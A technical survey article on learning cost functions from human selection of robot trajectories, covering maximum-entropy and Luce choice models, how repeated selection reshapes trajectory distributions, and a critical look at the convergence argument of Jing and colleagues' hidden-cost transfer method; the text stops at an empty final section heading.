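# Learning cost functions from human selection of trajectories, and when the process converges

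## Trajectories, costs and human choices

Preference-based cost learning is a way of teaching a machine a task that its user can recognise but cannot write down. For example, a simulated robot with eight joints may have learned to run in any direction, while its user wants it to run in only one. She has no formula over joint angles and torques that expresses this wish, and she cannot control eight joints at once to demonstrate a good run, but she can watch a batch of recorded runs and pick the ones she likes. A learning program can then keep those runs, retrain the robot to reproduce them, record a new batch and ask her again. Each new batch should contain more runs in the direction she wants. The program can also estimate a cost function, a rule that gives every run a number, with lower numbers for better runs.

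Jing, Ma and colleagues (2018) built a method around this loop in *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning*. They tested it on such a robot, with a computer program that knew the true cost selecting trajectories in place of a person. Whether the loop ends where the user wants it to, and whether the resulting cost function describes her wish, depends on how people choose and on what "ends" means, both of which need to be defined.

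### From demonstrations to choices

The field began with demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, looks for a cost function under which an expert's recorded behaviour is close to the best possible. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) describes a lasting difficulty with this approach, which is that many different costs fit the same behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues had addressed it in 2008 with the maximum-entropy model, a probabilistic model set out below. Demonstrations are also hard to give, and *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) points out that a person teaching a many-jointed arm has to supply the position of the whole arm at every moment. It used coactive feedback instead, in which the user provides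 a slightly better motion rather than the best one. In grocery-checkout tasks, the user either clicked on the first motion in a ranked list that was better than the robot's top choice, or pushed the arm by hand to improve one point of its path. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) required even less effort from people, who watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward from their answers, and a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took under an hour. The same method now helps to train language models, where the run is a piece of text and people compare two answers to one question. In robotics, *PAWS* (2026) still relies on short segments because people judge long runs unreliably, and *SP3O* (2026) updates the robot's behaviour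 from segment comparisons without fitting a reward model.

### Runs, policies and costs

A state $s$ describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and an action $a$ is what the robot does next. A *trajectory* is one complete run, written as a sequence of states and actions: $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy, the starting conditions and the physics of the environment together fix how likely every trajectory is:

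$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The user watches batches of runs sampled from this distribution. Retraining the policy changes the distribution, and so the runs she sees next.

The *per-step cost* $c(s,a)$ measures how undesirable it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. For the running robot, it could be minus the distance covered in the desired direction during that step. The *trajectory cost* is the sum over steps, $C(\tau) = \sum_t c(s_t, a_t)$, and the *expected cost* of a distribution $p$ over trajectories is the average, $\mathbb{E}_p[C] = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,C(\tau)$. Most work on reinforcement learning uses reward, which a learner tries to maximize. Cost is minus the reward, so lower is better. The *target cost* $C_{tar}$ describes what the user wants and is never shown to the learner.

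### The maximum-entropy model

To get from behaviour to a cost, or back, one needs a rule that connects them. The maximum-entropy model is the usual choice:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-C(\tau)),$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(-C)$ over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose only three trajectories exist, with costs 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and the expected cost is 0.42. Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. Finn and colleagues read the model as a picture of an expert who mostly does well: the cheapest trajectory is the most likely, and bad ones occur exponentially less often as they get worse.

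The name comes from a property of the formula. Entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log q(\tau)$, measures how spread out a distribution $q$ is, and among all distributions with a given expected cost the exponential one has the most entropy. It commits to a level of performance and to nothing further. A short calculation gives a closely related result. Let a learner look for the $q$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[C] - H(q)$, which rewards low cost and spread together. Since $C = -\log p - \log Z$ under the model,

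$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] - H(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)} - \log Z.$$

The sum on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so the exponential distribution is the unique minimiser.

That sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the average, over trajectories drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $q$ makes them than $p$ does. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of $|q(\tau) - p(\tau)|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of trajectories. Between the 67/24/9 distribution above and an even three-way split, the total variation distance is 0.33. The divergence is 0.27 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so the order of its arguments matters. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite if $q$ produces trajectories to which $p$ gives zero probability. In inverse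 reinforcement learning, as *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, choosing the cost that makes the expert's runs most likely is the same as minimising the divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's.

A *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how strongly cost influences behaviour. Weighting the entropy by $\lambda$ in the minimisation gives $p(\tau) \propto \exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)$. In the three-trajectory example, the best trajectory has probability 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 51% at a temperature of 2. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the lowest-cost trajectories, while at very high temperatures cost hardly matters. The probabilities depend only on the ratio $C/\lambda$, so doubling both the costs and the temperature leaves them unchanged, and a temperature is meaningful only once the units of cost are fixed. Jing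 and colleagues and Finn and colleagues omit the temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, replaces the entropy with the divergence from a prior distribution $p_0$, to keep the learner close to that prior. The solution is then $p_0(\tau)\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)$ after normalisation, which is the prior reweighted by cost. Honda notes that a similar expression appears in Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on human comparisons.

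In a random environment, a chance event such as a gust of wind can produce a trajectory that no policy chose. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore includes the environment's dynamics in the trajectory distribution, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to $\exp(-C(\tau))$ times the probability of the state changes along the way. Two trajectories of equal cost can then differ in probability because their state changes are not equally likely. The formula without this factor, which Jing and colleagues use, suits a robot whose starting state and actions determine the rest of the trajectory.

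### How a person picks

The other half of the problem is the person. For two trajectories $A$ and $B$, the *Bradley–Terry rule* gives the probability that she prefers $A$. Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, write it in costs:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(-C(A))}{\exp(-C(A)) + \exp(-C(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(C(B) - C(A)))}.$$

The chance of choosing one trajectory over another depends only on the gap between their costs. A person has a 73% chance of choosing the better trajectory when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. If the costs are equal, either choice is equally likely. Zhou and Dragan asked which of two robot-arm motions looked more sad, happy or hesitant, and fitted a cost for each style from 15 or 16 answers.

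With $K$ options on the screen, the *Luce rule* extends the formula. The person picks trajectory $i$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(-C(\tau_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-C(\tau_j))}.$$

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) treats such best-of-many queries as the general case, with pairwise comparison as $K = 2$. The Luce rule has the same form as the maximum-entropy model, but either could hold where the other fails. The maximum-entropy model describes how often a behaviour occurs among all possible behaviours, while the Luce rule describes how often a person picks it from the few she is looking at.

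One derivation of the Luce rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews, assumes that a person sees the value of each option with a random error and takes the one that looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, her choices follow the Luce rule exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead assumes only that she does well enough on average. The maximum-entropy distribution over her choices is again exponential, and the temperature is lower when she lets her average fall less far below the best option.

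Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, begins from a consistency requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his version, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. Write that ratio as $\psi(d)$ for a difference $d$. Comparing three options in a chain forces $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$, and if better options must also be likelier, $\psi$ must be exponential. With only two options, any increasing curve would satisfy the requirement, so someone who collects only pairwise comparisons cannot derive the Bradley–Terry curve from this axiom and has to assume it. Pitis offers the requirement as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, which leaves open whether people meet it.

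People do not always choose as the Luce rule predicts. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between routes around an obstacle. When offered one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same pair plus two close copies of the right-hand route. The Luce rule treats each copy as a separate option, so it predicts that 23% will go left, but 41% did. Although the group had only 37 people, the difference from the prediction was statistically significant. The problem arises naturally with trajectories, since a batch of sampled runs will often contain several that are nearly the same.

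People also depart from the Bradley–Terry rule by answering carelessly. The rule predicts that mistakes die out as the cost gap grows, but real people still misclick however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted chance of a correct choice at 95%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly that noise around a fixed preference cannot explain all the ways people fall short of their own aims. The exponential rules are best treated as a workable first model, since they are simple enough to prove results about, but researchers have measured ways in which they are wrong.

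### What "converges" can mean

Researchers mean different things when they say that a loop of selecting and retraining "converges". They may mean that the trajectory distribution approaches the target distribution, which is proportional to $\exp(-C_{tar})$, with the total variation distance or the divergence between them going to zero. They may also mean that the estimated cost function approaches the target cost, or that the expected target cost of the robot's runs falls and settles.

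If the distribution converges in total variation and costs are bounded, the expected cost converges too, because the expected costs of two distributions differ by at most the range of the costs times their total variation distance. But the expected cost can converge without the distribution converging. In the example with trajectories of cost 0, 1 and 2, a robot that takes the best one 79% of the time and the worst one 21% of the time has an expected cost of 0.42, the same as the target distribution, though it behaves differently. A robot that always takes the best one has an expected cost of 0, which is lower than the target's, but it has not converged to the target distribution either.

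A nearly correct distribution does not guarantee a nearly correct cost either. Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's cost is $-\log p(\tau)$, up to a constant. Suppose a trajectory has probability one in ten thousand under the target and one in a million under the learner. The error is negligible in total variation but amounts to 4.6 units of cost, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% one. An estimated cost can therefore be badly wrong on rare trajectories without anyone noticing, and those trajectories stop being rare if somebody later uses that cost to train a robot in a new setting.

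A method can aim only to lower the cost of the robot's motions, without recovering the cost function. Jain and colleagues measure their robot by regret, the average shortfall of its motions on the user's true score. Their guarantee covers regret but not recovery of the score itself. Jing and colleagues claim all three kinds of convergence: an expected cost that improves every round, a distribution that reaches the target, and a learned cost that approaches the target cost. In their transfer experiments, they measured the average target cost of the robot's runs. This average was close to the average for a policy trained on the true cost, so they concluded that the method had also learned the cost function.

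## How selecting trajectories changes the distribution they come from

Each round of the loop turns the robot's current distribution over trajectories, $p$, into a new one, $p'$. Every question about convergence is a question about how $p'$ depends on $p$ and on how the user chooses.

### The reweighting identity

Suppose the user keeps each trajectory $\tau$ with a chance proportional to some number $w(\tau)$, its *selection weight*. In a large batch, the share of trajectories equal to $\tau$ is $p(\tau)$, so the number of copies she keeps is proportional to $p(\tau)w(\tau)$. Dividing by the total over all trajectories gives

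$$p'(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,w(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]}.$$

A trajectory gains probability if its weight is above the average and loses probability if it is below. Doubling every weight changes nothing, because the factor cancels. For two trajectories $A$ and $B$, the average cancels as well:

$$\frac{p'(A)}{p'(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\cdot\frac{w(A)}{w(B)}.$$

One round of selection multiplies the odds between two trajectories by the ratio of their weights, and each later round multiplies the odds again by that round's ratio. A trajectory with zero probability stays at zero because the robot never produces it for the user to select.

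The identity describes the trajectories that the user keeps, and also the robot's next batch if refitting reproduces their distribution $p'$ exactly. Refitting usually uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the distribution $q$ that maximizes the average log-probability of the kept trajectories. That average equals $-H(p') - D(p'\,\|\,q)$, so it is highest at $q = p'$. A robot with a small batch or an inflexible policy will only come close to $p'$, but most of the theory is about the exact case.

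### Accepting and rejecting trajectories one at a time

In the simplest selection, the user looks at a single trajectory and accepts it with probability $a(\tau)$. The weight is then $a(\tau)$, and its average $\mathbb{E}_p[a]$ is the fraction of trajectories she keeps.

Statisticians use the same procedure, under the name *rejection sampling*, to draw from one distribution when they can only sample from another. Let $p_{tar}$ be the target distribution, and choose a constant $M$ so large that $M p(\tau) \geq p_{tar}(\tau)$ for every trajectory. Accept each trajectory with probability

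$$a(\tau) = \frac{p_{tar}(\tau)}{M\,p(\tau)}.$$

Multiplying the acceptance probability by $p(\tau)$ cancels the old distribution, which leaves $p' = p_{tar}$ after one round. Jing and colleagues model the user's selection this way. The acceptance probability depends on $p$ as well as on the target, so such a user must be less likely to accept a trajectory that the robot produces often.

The average acceptance rate is $1/M$, so she sees an average of $M$ trajectories for each one she keeps. If the robot produces the three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the smallest possible $M$ is about 2. She then accepts the best trajectory every time, the middle one 37% of the time and the worst 14% of the time, so she keeps about half of what she sees. $M$ is much larger when the robot rarely produces what she wants. If a trajectory has probability one in ten thousand under the target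 and one in a million under the robot, $M$ is at least 100. Long trajectories can increase $M$ further because small differences at each step multiply. If the target makes each of 100 steps only 10% more likely than the robot does, $M$ is at least $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

### Keeping the best fraction

A user can also sort a batch by cost and keep the fraction $f$ with the lowest cost. The weight is 1 for trajectories below the cutoff, 0 for those above it, and a value in between for ties at the cutoff. If there are no ties, the probability of each kept trajectory is multiplied by $1/f$, so their odds relative to each other stay the same. The divergence $D(p'\,\|\,p)$ is then $\log(1/f)$, whatever the costs were.

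When she keeps the best half in the example, she takes every copy of the best trajectory and half the copies of the middle one. Their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the worst trajectory disappears permanently. The algorithm of Jing and colleagues softens such a cut by putting a random share $\beta$ of the dropped trajectories back into the batch, so a trajectory that the user always drops has weight $\beta$ instead of 0.

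The boundary moves from round to round because a trajectory must be better to make the best half of a good batch than the best half of a poor one. A trajectory's weight therefore depends on the rest of the batch, as it does when the user picks a single favourite.

### Choosing one trajectory out of K

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of choice for image generators. Midjourney, for example, shows four images for each request, and the user enlarges the one she likes. Public datasets include these enlarged images, and later generators may train on them. The same mathematics applies to a robot's trajectories.

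In *K-choice selection*, the robot draws $K$ trajectories independently from $p$, and the user picks one by the Luce rule. To find the weight, consider the first position on her screen. It holds trajectory $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$. If it does, her chance of picking it is the Luce probability, averaged over the $K-1$ random rivals. The other positions are no different from the first, so the total chance of picking $\tau$ is $K$ times as large:

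$$p'(\tau) = p(\tau)\,H_K(\tau), \qquad H_K(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{K-1}\sim p}\left[\frac{K e^{-C(\tau)}}{e^{-C(\tau)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{-C(\tau_i)}}\right].$$

Ferbach and colleagues write the formula with a reward $r = -C$. The user picks one trajectory from each batch, so the average of $H_K$ under $p$ is exactly 1 and the formula needs no further normalisation.

The weight never exceeds $K$, because the fraction inside the brackets is always below 1 before it is multiplied by $K$. A trajectory appears on average $Kp(\tau)$ times in a batch, and the user cannot pick it more often than it appears. A pairwise choice ($K = 2$) can therefore at most double a trajectory's probability, however good the trajectory is. If the robot produces an excellent trajectory once in a million runs, it takes at least 19 rounds of pairwise choice for that trajectory to make up half of the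 robot's behaviour.

Within this limit, better trajectories always get larger weights. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove this for any $p$ and also bound how slowly selection can work. They assume rewards between $-1$ and 1 and a choice sharpness $s$, which multiplies the reward in the Luce rule and acts as an inverse temperature. If one trajectory is worse than another by at least $\Delta$, the ratio of its weight to the better one's is at most

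$$1 - \frac{(1 - e^{-s\Delta})(K-1)}{e^{2s} + K - 1}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is 0.92 for pairs and 0.41 for a choice among 100. The bound holds even though one line of the proof treats a ratio of averages as an average of ratios, which is wrong in general. The inequality holds for each set of rivals separately and therefore for the averages.

### The three-trajectory example

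In one round of pairwise choice, suppose three trajectories have equal probability and costs of 0, 1 and 2. The best trajectory is paired with another copy of itself, the middle one or the worst one, each a third of the time. The user picks it with probability 0.5, 0.731 and 0.881 respectively, which average to 0.704. Doubling this average gives a weight of 1.408, so the best trajectory's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.469. The middle trajectory loses to the best one as often as it beats the worst one, so its weight is exactly 1. The worst trajectory's weight is 0.592. The table compares this round with other kinds of selection from the same starting distribution.

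| Selection | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Luce choice, K = 2 | 0.469 | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.728 |
| Luce choice, K = 4 | 0.570 | 0.298 | 0.132 | 0.562 |
| Luce choice, K → ∞ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.425 |
| Error-free choice, K = 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Best half | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

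A noisy user choosing among four options does about as well here as a user who never makes a mistake choosing between two. In the pairwise row, the weight is not an exponential function of cost, since one unit of cost multiplies the odds by 1.41 between the best and middle trajectories but by 1.69 between the middle and worst.

### The limit of large K

As $K$ grows, the weight does become exponential. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$ leaves $e^{-C(\tau)}$ above and the average of $e^{-C}$ over the batch below. By the law of large numbers, this average settles at $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-C}]$, and the trajectory's own share of it vanishes. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that

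$$H_K(\tau) \to \frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-C}]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p'(\tau) \to \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{-C(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-C}]}.$$

Wei and colleagues add that for bounded rewards the whole distribution converges in total variation, and not only the probability of each single trajectory.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for judging how large $K$ must be. It analyses the same choice rule for language models, where a computer draws one of $n$ answers according to their scores. The divergence from the limiting distribution to the actual one is at most $\log(1 + v/K)$, where $v$ is the variance of $e^{-C}$ divided by the square of its mean. In the three-trajectory example, $v$ is 0.53, so the bound is 0.24 for $K = 2$ and 0.12 for $K = 4$, while the true divergences are 0.086 and 0.020. The paper also claims that the error cannot in general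 shrink faster than $1/K$. This appears to be mistaken, at least for a finite set of trajectories. Expanding $H_K$ for large $K$ gives an error of order $1/K$ in each probability and so order $1/K^2$ in the divergence, which agrees with the roughly fourfold drop between $K = 2$ and $K = 4$.

The infinite-$K$ limit is a poor approximation when good trajectories are rare. Suppose a trajectory with probability one in a million has a cost 10 units lower than all the others. The exponential formula multiplies its probability by about 21,600 in one round, to roughly 2%. A $K$-choice weight cannot exceed $K$, so a user would have to compare more than 21,000 trajectories at once to match this. For a person comparing a handful, results for infinite $K$ describe at most what her choices would do if she could see far more.

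### Repeated selection as optimisation with a weakening penalty

For infinite $K$, the effect of many rounds has a simple form. Each round multiplies the distribution by $e^{-C}$ and normalises it, so after $t$ rounds from a starting distribution $p_0$,

$$p_t(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{-t\,C(\tau)}.$$

The same distribution solves a problem that is familiar from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trainer usually looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to the model she began with. In terms of cost, she minimises

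$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] + \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_0$. This is Honda's objective with $p_0$ as the prior and $\beta$ as the temperature, so its solution $p^*$ is $p_0\,e^{-C/\beta}$ after normalisation. The proof runs as it did for the entropy: the objective equals $\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $q$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) carries out this calculation for whole trajectories. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from one line of algebra and recounts how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling each found it largely on their own.

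Setting $\beta = 1/t$ makes $p^*$ equal to $p_t$. As Ferbach and colleagues point out, $t$ rounds of selection with infinite $K$ therefore have the same result as reward maximisation with a penalty of strength $1/t$, even though the loop only imitates the trajectories the user picked and contains no reward term or penalty.

The equivalence also shows how strongly repeated selection optimises. If a trainer fixes $\beta$ in advance, the solution stays the same however long she runs her algorithm. Each round of selection also solves a penalised problem, with strength 1, but it penalises distance from the previous round's distribution, so the effective penalty for moving away from $p_0$ weakens every round. After ten rounds it is a tenth of what it was after the first. In the three-trajectory example, the best trajectory has probability 67% after one round, 87% after two and over 99% after five,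 while the expected cost falls from 0.42 to 0.15 and then to 0.007. Because the starting distribution was uniform, the first round already produces the target distribution, and every later round moves past it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with $p_0$ as the prior belief, $e^{-C/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $p^*$ as the updated belief. On this reading, a selection loop counts the same evidence again in every round. After ten rounds, the robot behaves as if the user's preference were ten times as strong, even though her preference has not changed or become more certain.

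The equivalence idealises both training and selection. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many training algorithms used in practice only approximate the penalised objective. Selection is slower when $K$ is finite. Each round multiplies a probability by at most $K$, so after $t$ rounds the divergence from $p_0$ is at most $t\log K$. In the example, two rounds of pairwise choice bring the expected cost to 0.48, compared with 0.15 when $K$ is infinite.

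If the user makes no mistakes, selection can also narrow the distribution much faster than the $1/t$ rule suggests. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for language models, where a program always picks the best of $N$ answers. Let $F(\tau)$ be the chance that a random trajectory from $p_0$ is no better than $\tau$, and suppose there are no ties. The best of $N$ trajectories is no better than $\tau$ only if all $N$ are, which has probability $F(\tau)^N$. A second round raises this to the power $N$ again, so $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^M$. For example, ten rounds of error-free pairwise choice are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 trajectories.

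Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ also solves a penalised problem, with $\log F$ as the reward and a penalty of strength $1/(N-1)$. After ten rounds of pairs, the strength is $1/1023$. This is not directly comparable with the noisy chooser's $1/10$, because the rewards differ, but the penalty here shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Real users may fall between these two cases. When the cost gaps are large, the Luce rule makes mistakes rare and selection is close to best-of-$K$. Once the remaining trajectories are nearly equal in cost, the user's choices are close to random and each round changes little.

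### What the learner does not need

None of these calculations requires the learner to know the cost. The user applies it when she chooses, and the learner only fits a distribution to the trajectories she kept, so it can discard the rest. Methods that fit a reward model to comparisons, such as that of Christiano and colleagues, need both the winner and the loser of each pair. Ferbach and colleagues stress that curated retraining uses neither a reward function nor the losing samples. Selection can therefore steer a model even when nobody intends it to, for example when the developers of an image generator collect popular pictures from the web without recording the alternatives that users passed over.

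However, a learner cannot recover the user's preference from the kept trajectories alone. If 47% of them are of the best kind, the robot may have produced all three kinds equally often for a user who chose between pairs by cost, or it may have produced the best kind 47% of the time for a user who picked at random. The two cases differ only in the ratio $p'(\tau)/p(\tau)$, so estimating the cost also requires knowing how often the robot produced each kind before the user chose.

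## The hidden-cost method and its convergence argument

Jing and colleagues designed their method for *task transfer*, in which a robot that can already do one task learns a related one. For the running robot, the *basic task* is to run in any direction, and the *target task* is to run in the direction the user wants. The learner starts with recorded runs from the basic task. Most transfer methods of the time needed demonstrations of the target task or a formula for its cost. This method uses the user's selections instead.

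Earlier preference-based methods focused on the utility function behind each comparison. Jing and colleagues also wanted to track the distribution of trajectories, because it determines what the user sees next and can be used in a convergence proof.

### The hidden cost

Under the maximum-entropy model, any distribution corresponds to some cost. If the robot's distribution in round $i$ is $p_i$, its implied cost $C_i$ is the one for which $p_i(\tau) = \exp(-C_i(\tau))/Z_i$. The *hidden cost* is the target cost minus this implied cost:

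$$C_h(\tau) = C_{tar}(\tau) - C_i(\tau).$$

In terms of costs, the user's acceptance probability under rejection sampling becomes

$$a(\tau) = \frac{p_{tar}(\tau)}{M\,p_i(\tau)} = \frac{Z_i}{M Z_{tar}}\exp(-C_h(\tau)),$$

so the chance that she keeps a trajectory falls exponentially as its hidden cost rises.

A worse trajectory can have a lower hidden cost than a better one if the robot produces it too rarely. Suppose trajectory $A$ has a target cost of 0 and trajectory $B$ a target cost of 1, while their implied costs are 0 and 3. The robot then produces $A$ about 20 times as often as $B$, compared with only 2.7 times as often under the target distribution. The hidden costs are 0 and $-2$, so the user corrects the shortage of $B$ by being 7.4 times as likely to accept a copy of $B$ as a copy of $A$.

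### One round of the algorithm

Each round begins with refitting, in which the learner trains two neural networks against each other using the trajectories the user kept in the previous round, or the basic-task demonstrations in the first round. The *generator* is the robot's policy. The *discriminator* takes a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the kept trajectories or from the generator. The learner repeatedly samples trajectories from the generator, updates the discriminator to separate them from the kept ones, and uses reinforcement learning to make the generator's actions harder to distinguish. After enough updates, the generator should produce trajectories with the same distribution as the kept set. The learner can calculate a cost for each state and action from the outputs of the two networks. In later rounds, both networks start from their previous weights, which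 saves training time.

The learner then samples a new batch of trajectories from the generator, and the user chooses which to keep and which to drop, dropping at most half. *Adversarial Task Transfer from Preference* (Ma, Jing and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, used batches of 1,000 trajectories for the simpler transfer tasks and 5,000 for the harder ones. The algorithm then returns a random fraction $\beta$ of the dropped trajectories to the kept ones, and the combined set serves as the demonstrations for the next round.

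The loop stops when the user drops less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a batch, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds. Ma and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for the simpler tasks and 0.1 for the harder ones. The algorithm returns the current generator as the policy for the target task. The learner trained that generator before the user's last selection, so that selection only determines whether the loop stops.

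The limit of one half and the return of dropped trajectories do not come from the theory. Ma and colleagues added them because they made early experiments more stable, but both change the selection rule. Rejection sampling accepts a share $1/M$ of the batch on average, so a user who drops no more than half can follow the rule only if $M$ is 2 or less. Returning a fraction $\beta$ means that a trajectory with acceptance probability $a$ enters the next training set with probability $a + \beta(1-a)$. If the user otherwise follows the rule exactly, the result is a mixture of the target and the old distribution:

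$$p'(\tau) = \lambda\,p_{tar}(\tau) + (1-\lambda)\,p_i(\tau), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta+\beta M}.$$

With $M = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.82, so one round removes 82% of the total variation distance to the target.

### What the experiments tested

Jing and colleagues ran all their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first tested the refitting without any selection, on four standard control tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and Reacher). The demonstrations came from an expert policy trained on a known cost. The generator's average cost came close to the expert's, and they report better results than with generative adversarial imitation learning, an established method of the same family. They took the similar average as evidence that the generator had recovered the expert's distribution, although very different distributions can have the same average cost.

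They then tested the whole loop on four transfer tasks:

| Environment | Basic task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Climb either of two peaks | Climb one specified peak |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | Reach either of two targets | Reach the point midway between them |
| Half-Cheetah, six joints | Run forward or backward | Run backward |
| Ant, eight joints | Run in any direction | Run in one specified direction |

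The program that simulated the user accepted trajectories according to the gap $C_{tar} - C_b$, where $C_b$ is the cost of the basic task. The learner's only information about this gap was which trajectories the program accepted.

Within 4 to 6 rounds, the robot performed nearly as well in MountainCar and Reacher as a policy trained directly on the target cost. Reacher was the harder task. In MountainCar, the runs fall into two groups and the user wants one of them, whereas the midpoint in Reacher is not a goal of either group.

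For Half-Cheetah and Ant, Jing and colleagues compared their method with MAML, which trains a policy in advance so that a few gradient steps on the true target cost adapt it to a new task. They also tried a policy pretrained by copying the basic task, and one started from random weights. They found their method comparable to MAML, though it may need more rounds on a hard task such as Ant. They counted one gradient step of MAML as equal to one round of selection, which favours their method because a round includes many network updates and the sorting of a large batch. However, MAML had access to the target cost, which was not available to their learner.

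Jing and colleagues estimate that the user would need fewer than 10 rounds, with fewer than 100 queries in each, but they do not define a query. If a batch has 1,000 trajectories, each query would have to cover more than ten on average. A person who spent two seconds on each trajectory would need nearly three hours to sort a batch of 5,000. Jing and colleagues suggest that rules imitating the user's choices could reduce this work.

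No people took part in these experiments. The program followed the assumed acceptance rule by construction, so its success is not evidence that people follow that rule. Jing and colleagues left measuring the quality of the recovered cost and bounding the number of rounds to future work. One direct test would be to compare the recovered cost with $C_{tar}$ on trajectories that the robot rarely produces. Another would be to train a new robot on the recovered cost and see what it does.

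In the method of Jing and colleagues, the basic task supplies behaviour, which the user judges afresh for the target task. More recent work on transfer tries to reuse the preferences themselves. *PrefO2O* (2026) derives artificial comparisons for the target task from comparisons on source tasks, so it needs no new human feedback on the target. It also reviews an earlier approach that uses MAML to train a reward model across several tasks. That model can then adapt to a new task from a few answers.

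### The argument in five premises

Jing and colleagues conclude that the robot's distribution converges to $p_{tar}$ and that the learned cost therefore approaches $C_{tar}$. Their argument is short and leaves some of its assumptions implicit. Written out, it has five premises:

1. **Coverage:** the robot's current distribution gives enough probability to every trajectory in the target distribution for a finite $M$ to exist.
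2. **Choice:** the user accepts each trajectory with probability $p_{tar}(\tau)/(M p_i(\tau))$.
3. **Improvement:** each selection lowers the expected hidden cost.
4. **Refitting:** adversarial training reproduces the distribution of the kept trajectories, so the next batch preserves the improvement.
5. **Limit:** the distribution on which the process settles is the target distribution.

Coverage and choice together determine how one selection changes the distribution. Under the improvement premise, this change lowers the expected hidden cost, and refitting carries it into the next round. If the expected hidden cost falls every round and has a lower bound, it must converge to some value. This does not establish where the distribution settles, so the argument also needs the premise about the limit.

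Jing and colleagues support the last three premises with mathematics. For the improvement premise, they sketch a proof that relies on a "linear expansion of cost". For the refitting premise, they offer two theorems that relate their adversarial training to guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues' method. For the limit premise, they argue that the acceptance probability of trajectories from the target distribution approaches 1, so that selection eventually changes nothing. The choice premise is a claim about people, so only experiments with people could confirm it.

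### Coverage and the number of trajectories to review

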